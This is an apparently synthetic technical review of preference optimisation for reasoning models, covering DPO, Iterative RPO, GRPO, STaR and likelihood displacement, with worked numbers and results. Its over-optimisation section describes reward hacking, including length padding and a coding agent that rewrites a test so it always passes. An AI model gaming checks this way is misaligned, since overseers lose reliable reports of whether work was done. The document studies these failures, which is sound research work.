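# Iterative and reference-free preference optimisation for reasoning models, and the problem of reward over-optimisation

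## Preference pairs, implicit rewards and over-optimisation: the basics

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then raises the probability of that response relative to the other. Developers first used the approach to make chatbots more helpful, with people as the judges. It also suits mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can replace the judge by checking the final answer. Some versions repeat the process over several rounds, each time using solutions from the latest model. Others drop the reference model, which normally limits how far training can move the model. All these methods optimise a measurable proxy for good reasoning, and past some point the proxy can keep improving without any improvement in the reasoning.

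A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before its final answer. Developers usually pre-train the model on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reproduce example responses, here worked solutions, token by token. The last stage is preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, where researchers call the model being trained the policy. They write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a model whose weights stay fixed, usually a copy of the policy from the end of supervised fine-tuning.

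### One problem, two solutions

Take a word problem of the kind found in GSM8K, the set of 8,500 grade-school problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A school buys 6 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 90 pencils. How many are left? The policy writes two solutions:

- 6 × 24 = 144, and 144 − 90 = 54. The answer is 54.
- 6 × 24 = 134, and 134 − 90 = 44. The answer is 44.

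A program compares each final answer with the stored answer, 54, and labels the solution ending in 54 right and the one ending in 44 wrong. These correctness labels turn the two solutions into a preference pair, with the right one as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. In practice the policy writes many solutions per problem. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) draws the chosen response at random from the right solutions and the rejected response at random from the wrong ones. It skips a problem if its solutions are all right or all wrong, because they can't form a pair. Its checker can't rely on plain text matching, because it has to recognise that 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 are the same answer.

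The label depends only on the final answer. A third solution might read "6 × 24 = 134, and 134 − 90 = 54". The two errors cancel, so the checker marks it correct.

### From comparisons to rewards

To train on comparisons one needs a link between "this response won" and a numerical score. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

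$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the reward gap is 0, each response is equally likely to be preferred. The higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time if the gap is 1, and 95% of the time if it is 3. No finite gap gives a probability of 100%.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that came before the direct methods, developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons under this assumption. They then train the policy to score well on it, subject to a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

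$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and reference agree, and it grows as the policy favours responses that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

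### Deriving DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) solves this same problem without fitting a reward model or using reinforcement learning. The derivation takes three steps.

**The optimal policy.** Fix a prompt and define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

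The partition function $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. The penalised objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \| \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the optimal policy is $\pi^*$.

As an example of the formula, suppose right solutions get reward 1, wrong ones get 0, and the reference model solves a problem 30% of the time. The optimal policy then solves it 54% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 76% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. The probability of every right solution is multiplied by the same factor, so the relative odds of any two right solutions stay the same, and a solution the reference model never produces still has probability zero.

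**The reward, rewritten.** Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

**The cancellation.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the policy and the reference model. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and the part of the reward that survives the subtraction is the implicit reward of a response:

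$$s_\theta(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Asking for the weights that make the observed preferences most likely then gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Rafailov and colleagues show that omitting $Z(x)$ loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by a term that depends only on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

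### One pair in numbers

Suppose a model writes one correct solution of 100 tokens and one incorrect solution of 200 tokens to a harder problem. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

| | Chosen (right) | Rejected (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 |
| Log-probability under the policy | −60 | −100 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −62 | −98 |
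| Policy minus reference | +2 | −2 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

The DPO margin is 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this gives the chosen response a 60% chance of being preferred, and the loss is −log σ(0.4) = 0.513. The loss has fallen from 0.693 at the start of training, when the policy and reference were identical and the margin was 0.

The reference model keeps the policy from drifting too far, and in this example it also corrects for length. The policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −100. Most of that gap of 40 arises because the chosen response is half as long, and each extra token adds another negative number. The reference model has a gap of 36, so subtracting it leaves 4, which is the part due to training. An objective without a reference model has to deal with length some other way. SimPO, for instance,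 divides the log-probability by the number of tokens.

The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, weighted by σ(−margin), which is 0.40 for this pair. At a margin of 4 the weight would be 0.02, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly by that much have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

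When human judges disagree about a pair, their disagreement implies a finite reward gap. A correctness checker prefers the right solution to the wrong one every time, which under Bradley-Terry requires an infinite gap. The DPO loss on such a pair therefore has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) relays this argument from Azar and colleagues, whose remedy, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a specific target. With a coefficient of 0.1, the target for the difference in log-ratios is 5. The pair above stands at 4, so IPO would push it up to 5 and pull it back if it went higher.

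*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can move far from the reference model's while the ratio stays the same. The KL constraint that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes as implicit in the reference model therefore holds for the idealised problem in the derivation, but is not guaranteed for a finite set of pairs with one-sided labels.

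### GRPO, the online comparison

Researchers now usually compare preference methods on reasoning tasks with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method, meaning that it trains on new solutions from the current policy or a very recent copy. For each problem, the policy writes a group of solutions (64 in the original work). Each solution receives a reward $r_i$ and an advantage $A_i = (r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and it clips each update to keep the steps small. If 2 of 8 solutions are right and the reward is 1 or 0, the right ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones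 −0.58. If all 8 receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem. The group average replaces the value network, a second large model that the older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains to predict rewards. DeepSeek scored solutions with a learned reward model and added a KL penalty to the loss, but both choices have since become optional. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) formulates GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards from a checker, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves out the KL penalty.

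### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score, a correctness label and an implicit reward are all proxies that training optimises because nobody can measure the desired quality directly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In training, this happens at the stage called over-optimisation, when further optimisation still improves the proxy but true quality stalls or falls. The term applies to this pattern regardless of what the model is doing to produce it.

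Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of it. Human labels were too expensive for the number of data points they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold score $R$:

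$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy model and the amount of data it was trained on. Best-of-n reaches its peak at $d = a/(2b)$ and reinforcement learning at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and optimising past the peak lowers the true reward. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still fit.

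They also found that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training halt sooner, as early stopping would. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings, but it is a reason not to assume that the penalty solves over-optimisation. A larger limitation is that the study measures "true quality" by another model's score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) keeps that design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, and derives a law that explicitly includes the amount of preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found similar curves for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

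### Reward hacking and length exploitation

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the intended task. Unlike over-optimisation, it can be found in a single response. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions from their training data because a model can be marked correct for picking an option without any useful reasoning.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers use reward hacking, over-optimisation and several other names as near-synonyms. Formal definitions also differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if there are any two policies that it ranks in the opposite order from the true reward. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards only work in the attic. Cleaning the attic alone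 then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would prefer the two. Over the set of all possible policies, including randomised ones, practically every useful proxy is hackable by this definition, so calling a proxy hackable means only that hacking is possible.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower test, which starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. This separates cases that the looser usage treats as the same. Suppose true accuracy climbs from 30% to 60%, then falls to 45%, where the proxy reaches its maximum. Training has gone on too long, but the final model is still more accurate than the base policy,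 so this definition does not count it as hacking. The behavioural definition is more useful for work on reasoning models because it focuses on what the model did. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) takes this approach. It separates exploitation of a learned reward, of visible test cases and of the surrounding software, and argues against combining them into one rate.

Length exploitation means gaining reward through a response's length rather than its quality. Longer responses alone are not evidence of it, since a hard problem may need more steps. To test for it, researchers can check whether reward still rises among responses of similar length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this with 7-billion-parameter Llama models trained with PPO on three sets of preference data. They sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared rewards before and after training within each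 band. Improvement within bands made up only 2% of the total reward gain on long-form question answering, 27% on synthetic dialogues and 53% on technical questions. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On the question-answering task, the resulting model won 56% of comparisons with its starting point, against 58% for ordinary PPO. A set of language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers.

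DPO shows the same tendency. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model on dialogues in which preferred answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, a difference of about 5%. Training amplified this small bias, and the model's answers were about twice as long as those in the data.

Length exploitation, reward hacking and over-optimisation can occur together. For example, a summarising model trained against a reward model that overrates long text might exploit length by filling its summaries with repetition until they no longer summarise. This is also reward hacking, because the model scores well without doing the task, and over-optimisation, because the score keeps rising while readers like the summaries less and less.

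They can also occur separately. A faulty grader can cause over-optimisation alone if it scores most responses accurately from 0 to 10 but gives a random one in a thousand a score of 100. Choosing the best of 10 responses by score improves real quality. Choosing the best of 10,000 almost always selects a misgraded response of only average quality, even though nothing in the response caused the error. This example depends on the errors being rare and enormous. Gao and colleagues show that when quality and independent errors both follow a normal distribution, the errors make real gains smaller than the gains in proxy score but cannot turn them into losses.

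Reward hacking can occur on its own. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that rewrites a software test so that it always passes. Length plays no part, and the agent might do this early in a training run, while average real performance is still improving. Length exploitation can also occur on its own, as when a policy pads a correct 100-token solution to 200 tokens because a reward model gives longer text a higher reward. The padded solution still completes the task and is no worse than the original.

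## Training on correct and incorrect chains of thought, round after round

DPO as derived above trains on one fixed set of pairs. If the policy generated those pairs itself, a little training removes many of the mistakes they contain, and the set may not include the mistakes the policy still makes. The natural remedy is to have the improved model generate a new set and train again. By early 2024 several groups had done this with chatbots. Their models followed instructions better, but scores on reasoning tasks rose only a little and sometimes fell. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) reworked the procedure for problems whose answers a program can check, and called the result Iterative RPO.

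### The algorithm

The method needs a model $M_0$ that already follows instructions, a set of problems and the final answer to each. It does not need worked solutions. One round has five steps:

1. The current model, $M_t$, writes $N$ solutions to every problem, with enough randomness in the sampling that they differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the stored one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
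3. For each problem, the first right solution pairs with the first wrong one, the second with the second, and so on until there are $K$ pairs. When either list runs out, the pairing goes back to its top. A problem with no right solutions, or no wrong ones, drops out.
4. A new model starts from the weights of $M_t$ and trains on the pairs, with a frozen copy of $M_t$ as the reference model.
5. The trained model, $M_{t+1}$, writes the solutions for the next round and serves as its reference. The problems stay the same, and the old pairs play no further part.

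Suppose the model gets 4 of 30 solutions right and $K$ is 10. Each right solution then appears in two or three pairs, and 16 of the 26 wrong ones go unused. Later in training, right solutions tend to outnumber wrong ones, and a single wrong solution may appear in all ten pairs.

The loss for each pair adds one term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w) - s_\theta(y_l)\big) \;-\; \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

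Here $s_\theta$ is the implicit reward with $M_t$ as the reference, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen response in tokens, counting both the chain of thought and the answer. The second part, weighted by $\alpha$, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. It directly raises the probability of the right solution, which plain DPO can lower.

The pair in the DPO example has a DPO term of 0.513. Its correct solution has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −60, so the NLL term is 60/100 = 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, the total loss is 1.113. At the start of the round, when the policy still matched the reference, the total loss was 0.693 + 0.62 = 1.313.

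The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each term pushes up the log-probability of the right solution. For this pair, the DPO term contributes β × 0.40 = 0.04 and the NLL term contributes 1/100 = 0.01. The DPO push shrinks as the margin grows, falling to 0.002 at a margin of 4, while the NLL push stays at 0.01. On pairs that the policy already orders correctly, the loss therefore acts mostly like fine-tuning on right solutions. The NLL push is weaker on long solutions because the term is divided by length, so at 1,000 tokens it would be only 0.001.

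Because the reference model changes every round, the KL penalty behind DPO limits the size of each step but not the total distance from $M_0$. According to the formula for the optimal policy, with right-or-wrong rewards, one round multiplies the odds of a right solution by $e^{1/\beta}$. The model in the earlier example, which went from solving a problem 30% of the time to 54% with $\beta = 1$, would reach 76% after a second such round and 90% after a third. Two rounds at $\beta = 1$ give exactly the same result as one round at $\beta = 0.5$, so if training worked as well as the formula assumes, repeating it would be no better than choosing a smaller $\beta$ once. Any advantage of repetition has to come from what the formula leaves out, chiefly that real training uses only a handful of sampled solutions per problem.

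### STaR, Self-Rewarding Language Models and SPIN

Researchers had trained models on their own successful reasoning before. The Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in *STaR* (2022), starts by showing a model a few worked examples and having it reason through many problems. Where the model fails, it receives the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. Fine-tuning on all the reasoning that ended in a correct answer completes the round, and then the cycle repeats. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes this last step as standard supervised fine-tuning on the filtered solutions, which amounts to minimising

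$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{STaR}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,:\,y \text{ right}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

STaR's loss does not include wrong solutions. STaR also needs a model that performs above chance from the start, and GPT-2 could not start improving even on arithmetic. Iterative RPO has a milder form of the same limitation, since a problem the model never solves yields no preference pairs unless someone supplies a correct solution.

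Two methods from early 2024 trained on pairs of responses. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, Yuan and colleagues had the model grade its own responses and write new prompts for each round. Pang and colleagues dropped both steps because both rely on a language model to judge correctness, which it does unreliably on reasoning problems. SPIN, by Chen and colleagues, always uses a human-written response as the chosen one and the model's response from the previous round as the rejected one. This requires a full human response to every prompt. It also limits how far the model can improve, because once it writes as well as the humans did, the chosen response is no better than the rejected one.

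| Method | Chosen response | Rejected response | Basis for the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Model's right solutions | None | Stored answer | Fine-tuning |
| Self-Rewarding | Model's own response | Model's own response | Model's own grades | DPO |
| SPIN | Human-written response | Model's own response | Human always wins | Similar to DPO |
| Iterative RPO | Model's right solution | Model's wrong solution | Stored answer | DPO plus NLL |

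### Results on Llama 2

Pang and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of the roughly 7,500 GSM8K training problems, which gave 10 pairs per problem. After filtering, about 55,000 to 60,000 pairs remained per round. For GSM8K, they also added the human-written solution to the correct ones, so that problems the model never solved could still contribute pairs. They tried four values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and settled on $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

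They repeated the experiment on two other datasets, ARC and MATH. ARC consists of multiple-choice science questions without written reasoning, so the model wrote all the chains of thought. MATH contains 12,500 competition problems that are much harder than those in GSM8K. For each MATH problem, the model wrote 20 solutions, which gave 15 pairs.

The scores below are percentages of test problems solved with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token.

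| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuning on right solutions, one round | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| Plain DPO, one round | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Iterative RPO, round 1 | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| Iterative RPO, round 2 | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| Iterative RPO, round 3 | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |
| Iterative RPO, round 4 | 81.6 | – | – |

The fairest comparison is between single rounds. On GSM8K, one round of Iterative RPO scored 7.9 points higher than fine-tuning on correct solutions, which Pang and colleagues treat as the first round of STaR. Their measurements during training suggest why. Fine-tuning on correct solutions raised the probability of incorrect ones almost as much, which is not so surprising, since correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem share most of their wording. Training on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions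 raised the probability of the correct ones and lowered that of the incorrect ones.

The advantage varied a lot between datasets, though. On MATH, the first round scored only 0.9 points higher than fine-tuning, so the wrong solutions added little there. Later rounds widened the gap, but Pang and colleagues ran only one round of STaR, so it is unclear what repeated fine-tuning would have scored. The NLL term's contribution also varied. Plain DPO did not improve the MATH score and scored lower than fine-tuning on GSM8K, but on ARC it accounted for 5 of the 7 points gained in the first round.

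The GSM8K result was competitive for its model size at the time. MetaMath and WizardMath had brought Llama 2 70B to 82.3% and 81.6% with large amounts of additional training data, while Iterative RPO used only the original problems. GPT-4 scored 92.0%.

### Another round or more pairs?

To check whether a second round helps only because it adds new pairs, Pang and colleagues reran the first round with twice as many pairs per problem. This raised GSM8K accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while a second round raised it to 78.0%. Doubling the data for STaR gave the same small improvement, from 65.2% to 66.9%. Accuracy after the first round was 73.1% whether or not the model had been fine-tuned on the correct solutions beforehand.

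The doubling experiment rules out the number of pairs alone as the explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a second round changes two things. The pairs come from a better model, and the reference changes, which lets the policy move further from $M_0$. Separating these effects would require a run with fresh pairs and the original reference, which Pang and colleagues do not report. Their tuning weakly suggests that the new pairs are the cause. They tried $\beta = 0.05$, which would have let the policy move further in a single round, but preferred 0.1.

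### Why the gains shrink

The four rounds on GSM8K added 17.5, 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5 points. Gains in points have to shrink as a score approaches 100%, but the share of remaining errors that each round removed also fell, from 39% to 18%, then 14%, then 3%. On ARC-Challenge, the last round's gain of half a point is about six questions out of 1,172, so it could be due to chance.

Pang and colleagues point out that every round uses the same training questions, and the model can learn only so much from them. The supply of wrong answers also shrinks. On ARC, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer gave any wrong answers to many of the questions.

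A short calculation shows how abruptly this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ independent solutions include at least one right and one wrong is

$$P(\text{pair}) = 1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

With 30 solutions, a problem that the model solves 90% of the time still yields a pair 96% of the time. This falls to 26% at a success rate of 99%, and to 3% at 99.9%. Pairs also become rare for problems that the model almost never solves.

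Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.8 to 1.3 in the later rounds to get more wrong answers, since a higher temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. On GSM8K, the number of pairs stayed between 55,000 and 60,000 but the gains still shrank, so a shortage of pairs can't be the whole explanation. Some of these pairs may also repeat the same wrong solution, because the pairing rule uses one wrong solution ten times if there are no others.

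Another way is to draw more solutions. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured how much this helps in DPO-R1, a closely related procedure that makes one pair per problem from a solution that passes the checker and a random one that fails. Llama 3.1 8B produced an average of 5,246 usable pairs per round with 2 solutions per problem, and 16,241 with 16. For the stronger Qwen3 4B, an open model from Alibaba, going from 8 solutions to 16 added only 561 pairs to the previous 8,403, presumably because it nearly always or nearly never solves most of the remaining problems.

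Rao and colleagues' own method, PACE, builds preference pairs from problems the model fails. The model writes two solutions. If both are wrong, it sees one of them with the correct answer and writes a corrected version. The correction becomes the chosen response and the failed attempt becomes the rejected one. Showing the model the answer resembles the hints in STaR. A filter then removes the final answer from the correction and checks that the model reaches it again from the reasoning alone, to catch corrections that merely work backwards from the answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, PACE averaged 22.2% over five mathematics benchmarks, against 20.7% for DPO-R1 with 16 solutions and 21.7% with 2. The reported spread is about half a point, so the lead over the two-solution version is slight. On Qwen3 4B, PACE and the 16-solution version were about level, though PACE took roughly a fifth of the processing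 time.

Using new problems is the more direct remedy. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) describes three ways of scheduling problems across rounds. With 790,000 mathematics problems, each round used a different subset of about 160,000, partly to keep the policy from shifting too far at once. With 300,000 mathematics problems, every round used all of them, and training stopped when scores stopped improving significantly. For programming tasks, each round mixed new problems with old ones.

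### Newer models

Llama 2 started from a low base and had not previously been trained by reinforcement learning on checked answers. Models that have had such training gain much less. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, DPO-R1 with 16 solutions per problem raised the five-benchmark average from 55.2% to 57.8% for Qwen3 4B and from 54.6% to 56.9% for Qwen3 8B. They attribute the small gains to the Qwen3 models' earlier reinforcement learning. Before DPO-R1, the 4B model already solved 84.6% of a 500-problem sample of MATH.

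A weak starting model doesn't guarantee a large gain either. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 17.9% to 21.5% in the first round of DPO-R1, then fell to 20.7% by the fourth. Rao and colleagues blame solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which turn up more often in searches over more samples.

### Outside mathematics

The same method can be used for any task whose final answer is easy to check. *ExCoT* (Zhai, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query in SQL. It runs each generated query and compares the result with that of a known correct query, so a query can count as correct even if it is written differently.

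Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o write up to 32 solutions per question. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the correct ones, then trained it with DPO on pairs of GPT-4o's correct and incorrect solutions. In two more rounds, Llama wrote the solutions itself. On the development set of BIRD, a benchmark of questions about real-world databases, accuracy rose from 57.37% to 58.14% after fine-tuning, 66.30% after training on GPT-4o's pairs and 68.51% after the last two rounds. On a second benchmark, Spider, accuracy rose from 78.81% to 86.59% over the whole procedure.

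GPT-4o's pairs were largely replaceable. When Zhai and colleagues left them out and ran three rounds on Llama's own pairs, the model still reached 67.08% on BIRD. The chain of thought mattered more, as a version trained on queries with no reasoning before them ended at 59.97%. This fits the idea that the model learns something about the intermediate steps from the pairs, although the label depends only on the result.

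As on ARC, the supply of pairs shrank, from more than 2,000 after fine-tuning to about 560 in a third round on the model's own solutions. The late rounds brought smaller gains or losses. Zhai and colleagues also compared ways of choosing pairs. With GPT-4o's solutions, pairing a correct query with the most different incorrect one worked best (66.30%, against 61.99% for the most similar). With the model's own solutions, the most similar pairs did slightly better than the most different (67.21% against 66.95%), but the gap is too small to support a firm conclusion.

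Some later methods rely more on a stronger model, which makes their results harder to interpret as self-improvement. In *LegalDrill*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to answer yes-or-no legal questions, using pairs of responses written by a stronger model. The stronger model diagnoses the small model's errors, writes a wrong response that imitates one of them, and then writes a corrected version. Qwen3 1.7B went from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts, but much of that gain is probably knowledge from the stronger model, since it wrote both responses in every pair.

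*TELLER* (Li, Peng and Decker, 2026) stays closer to the loss of Iterative RPO, combining a DPO term with an NLL term, but its DPO term also uses log-probabilities averaged over length. The task is to match a table cell to the right entry in Wikidata, a public knowledge base, so that "Paris" in a column of cities links to the capital of France and not to a person of that name. In each round, Llama 3.1 8B reasons through the training examples. Its wrong responses become the rejected ones, and stronger models supply the chosen ones.

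With that change and TELLER's settings of $\beta = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the NLL term starts each round pushing up the chosen response more than three times as hard as the preference term does. In the earlier 100-token example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the preference term would start out five times as strong as the NLL term. TELLER is therefore closer to imitation of its teachers, with the model's own errors as a secondary signal.

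Accuracy on the main test set of 9,741 table cells rose from 79.09% to 79.37% in the first round and 81.85% in the second, while the number of pairs fell from 4,976 to 3,581. The second round gained more than the first, against the usual pattern, but two rounds are too few to tell when the gains would run out. Some of the improvement may have come from more outputs finishing within the 768-token budget, since the share with a complete chain of thought rose from 87.09% to 91.86%. On a second test set, where nearly all outputs were complete from the start, accuracy barely changed, from 92.90% to 92.95%. A version of the model that gave only the answer, without reasoning, did better on both sets, scoring 88.20% on the first and 94.50% on the second after two rounds of ordinary DPO.

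## Why training can lower the probability of correct solutions

Plain DPO can make correct solutions less likely, even though training on preference pairs is meant to make them more likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as training that reduces the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses lower than when it started. Because probabilities sum to one, any probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose goes to other responses, which may be better or worse.

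DPO training can lower the probability of correct solutions because the loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. This gap widens when the chosen response gains probability and the rejected one loses it, but also when both lose probability and the rejected one loses proportionally more.

Suppose a problem has only three possible responses: a right answer A, a wrong answer B, and a response C that appears in no training pair.

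| | A (chosen) | B (rejected) | C (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability under the new policy | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, A's implicit reward is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = −0.139, and B's is 0.1 × log(0.001/0.4) = −0.599. The margin has grown from 0 to 0.460, so the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.489, even though A has lost three quarters of its probability.

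The NLL term in Iterative RPO penalises such a move directly. If $\alpha = 1$ and A is a single token, the term adds −log 0.4 = 0.916 before the move and −log 0.1 = 2.303 after it. The total loss rises from 1.609 to 2.792, so the move no longer reduces it.

Real solutions have many tokens, however, and Iterative RPO divides the NLL term by the token count. If A had 100 tokens, the move would lower the total from 0.702 to 0.512, so the NLL term would not prevent it. With these probabilities, the term prevents the move only if A has at most six tokens. On longer solutions it sets a much looser limit. The DPO part starts at 0.693 and cannot go below zero, so it can offset a drop of at most 0.693 in the average log-probability per token, which amounts to halving the typical token's probability. Within that limit, the NLL term still favours raising the solution's probability but does not prevent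 it from falling.

### How one update can lower both probabilities

The example shows that the loss permits displacement, but not why training would move that way. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, trace it to what they call gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, meaning the directions in which to change the model's weights to raise each one fastest. A DPO step moves the weights along $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities then change by

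$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current margin. The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the same change in weights would raise both responses.

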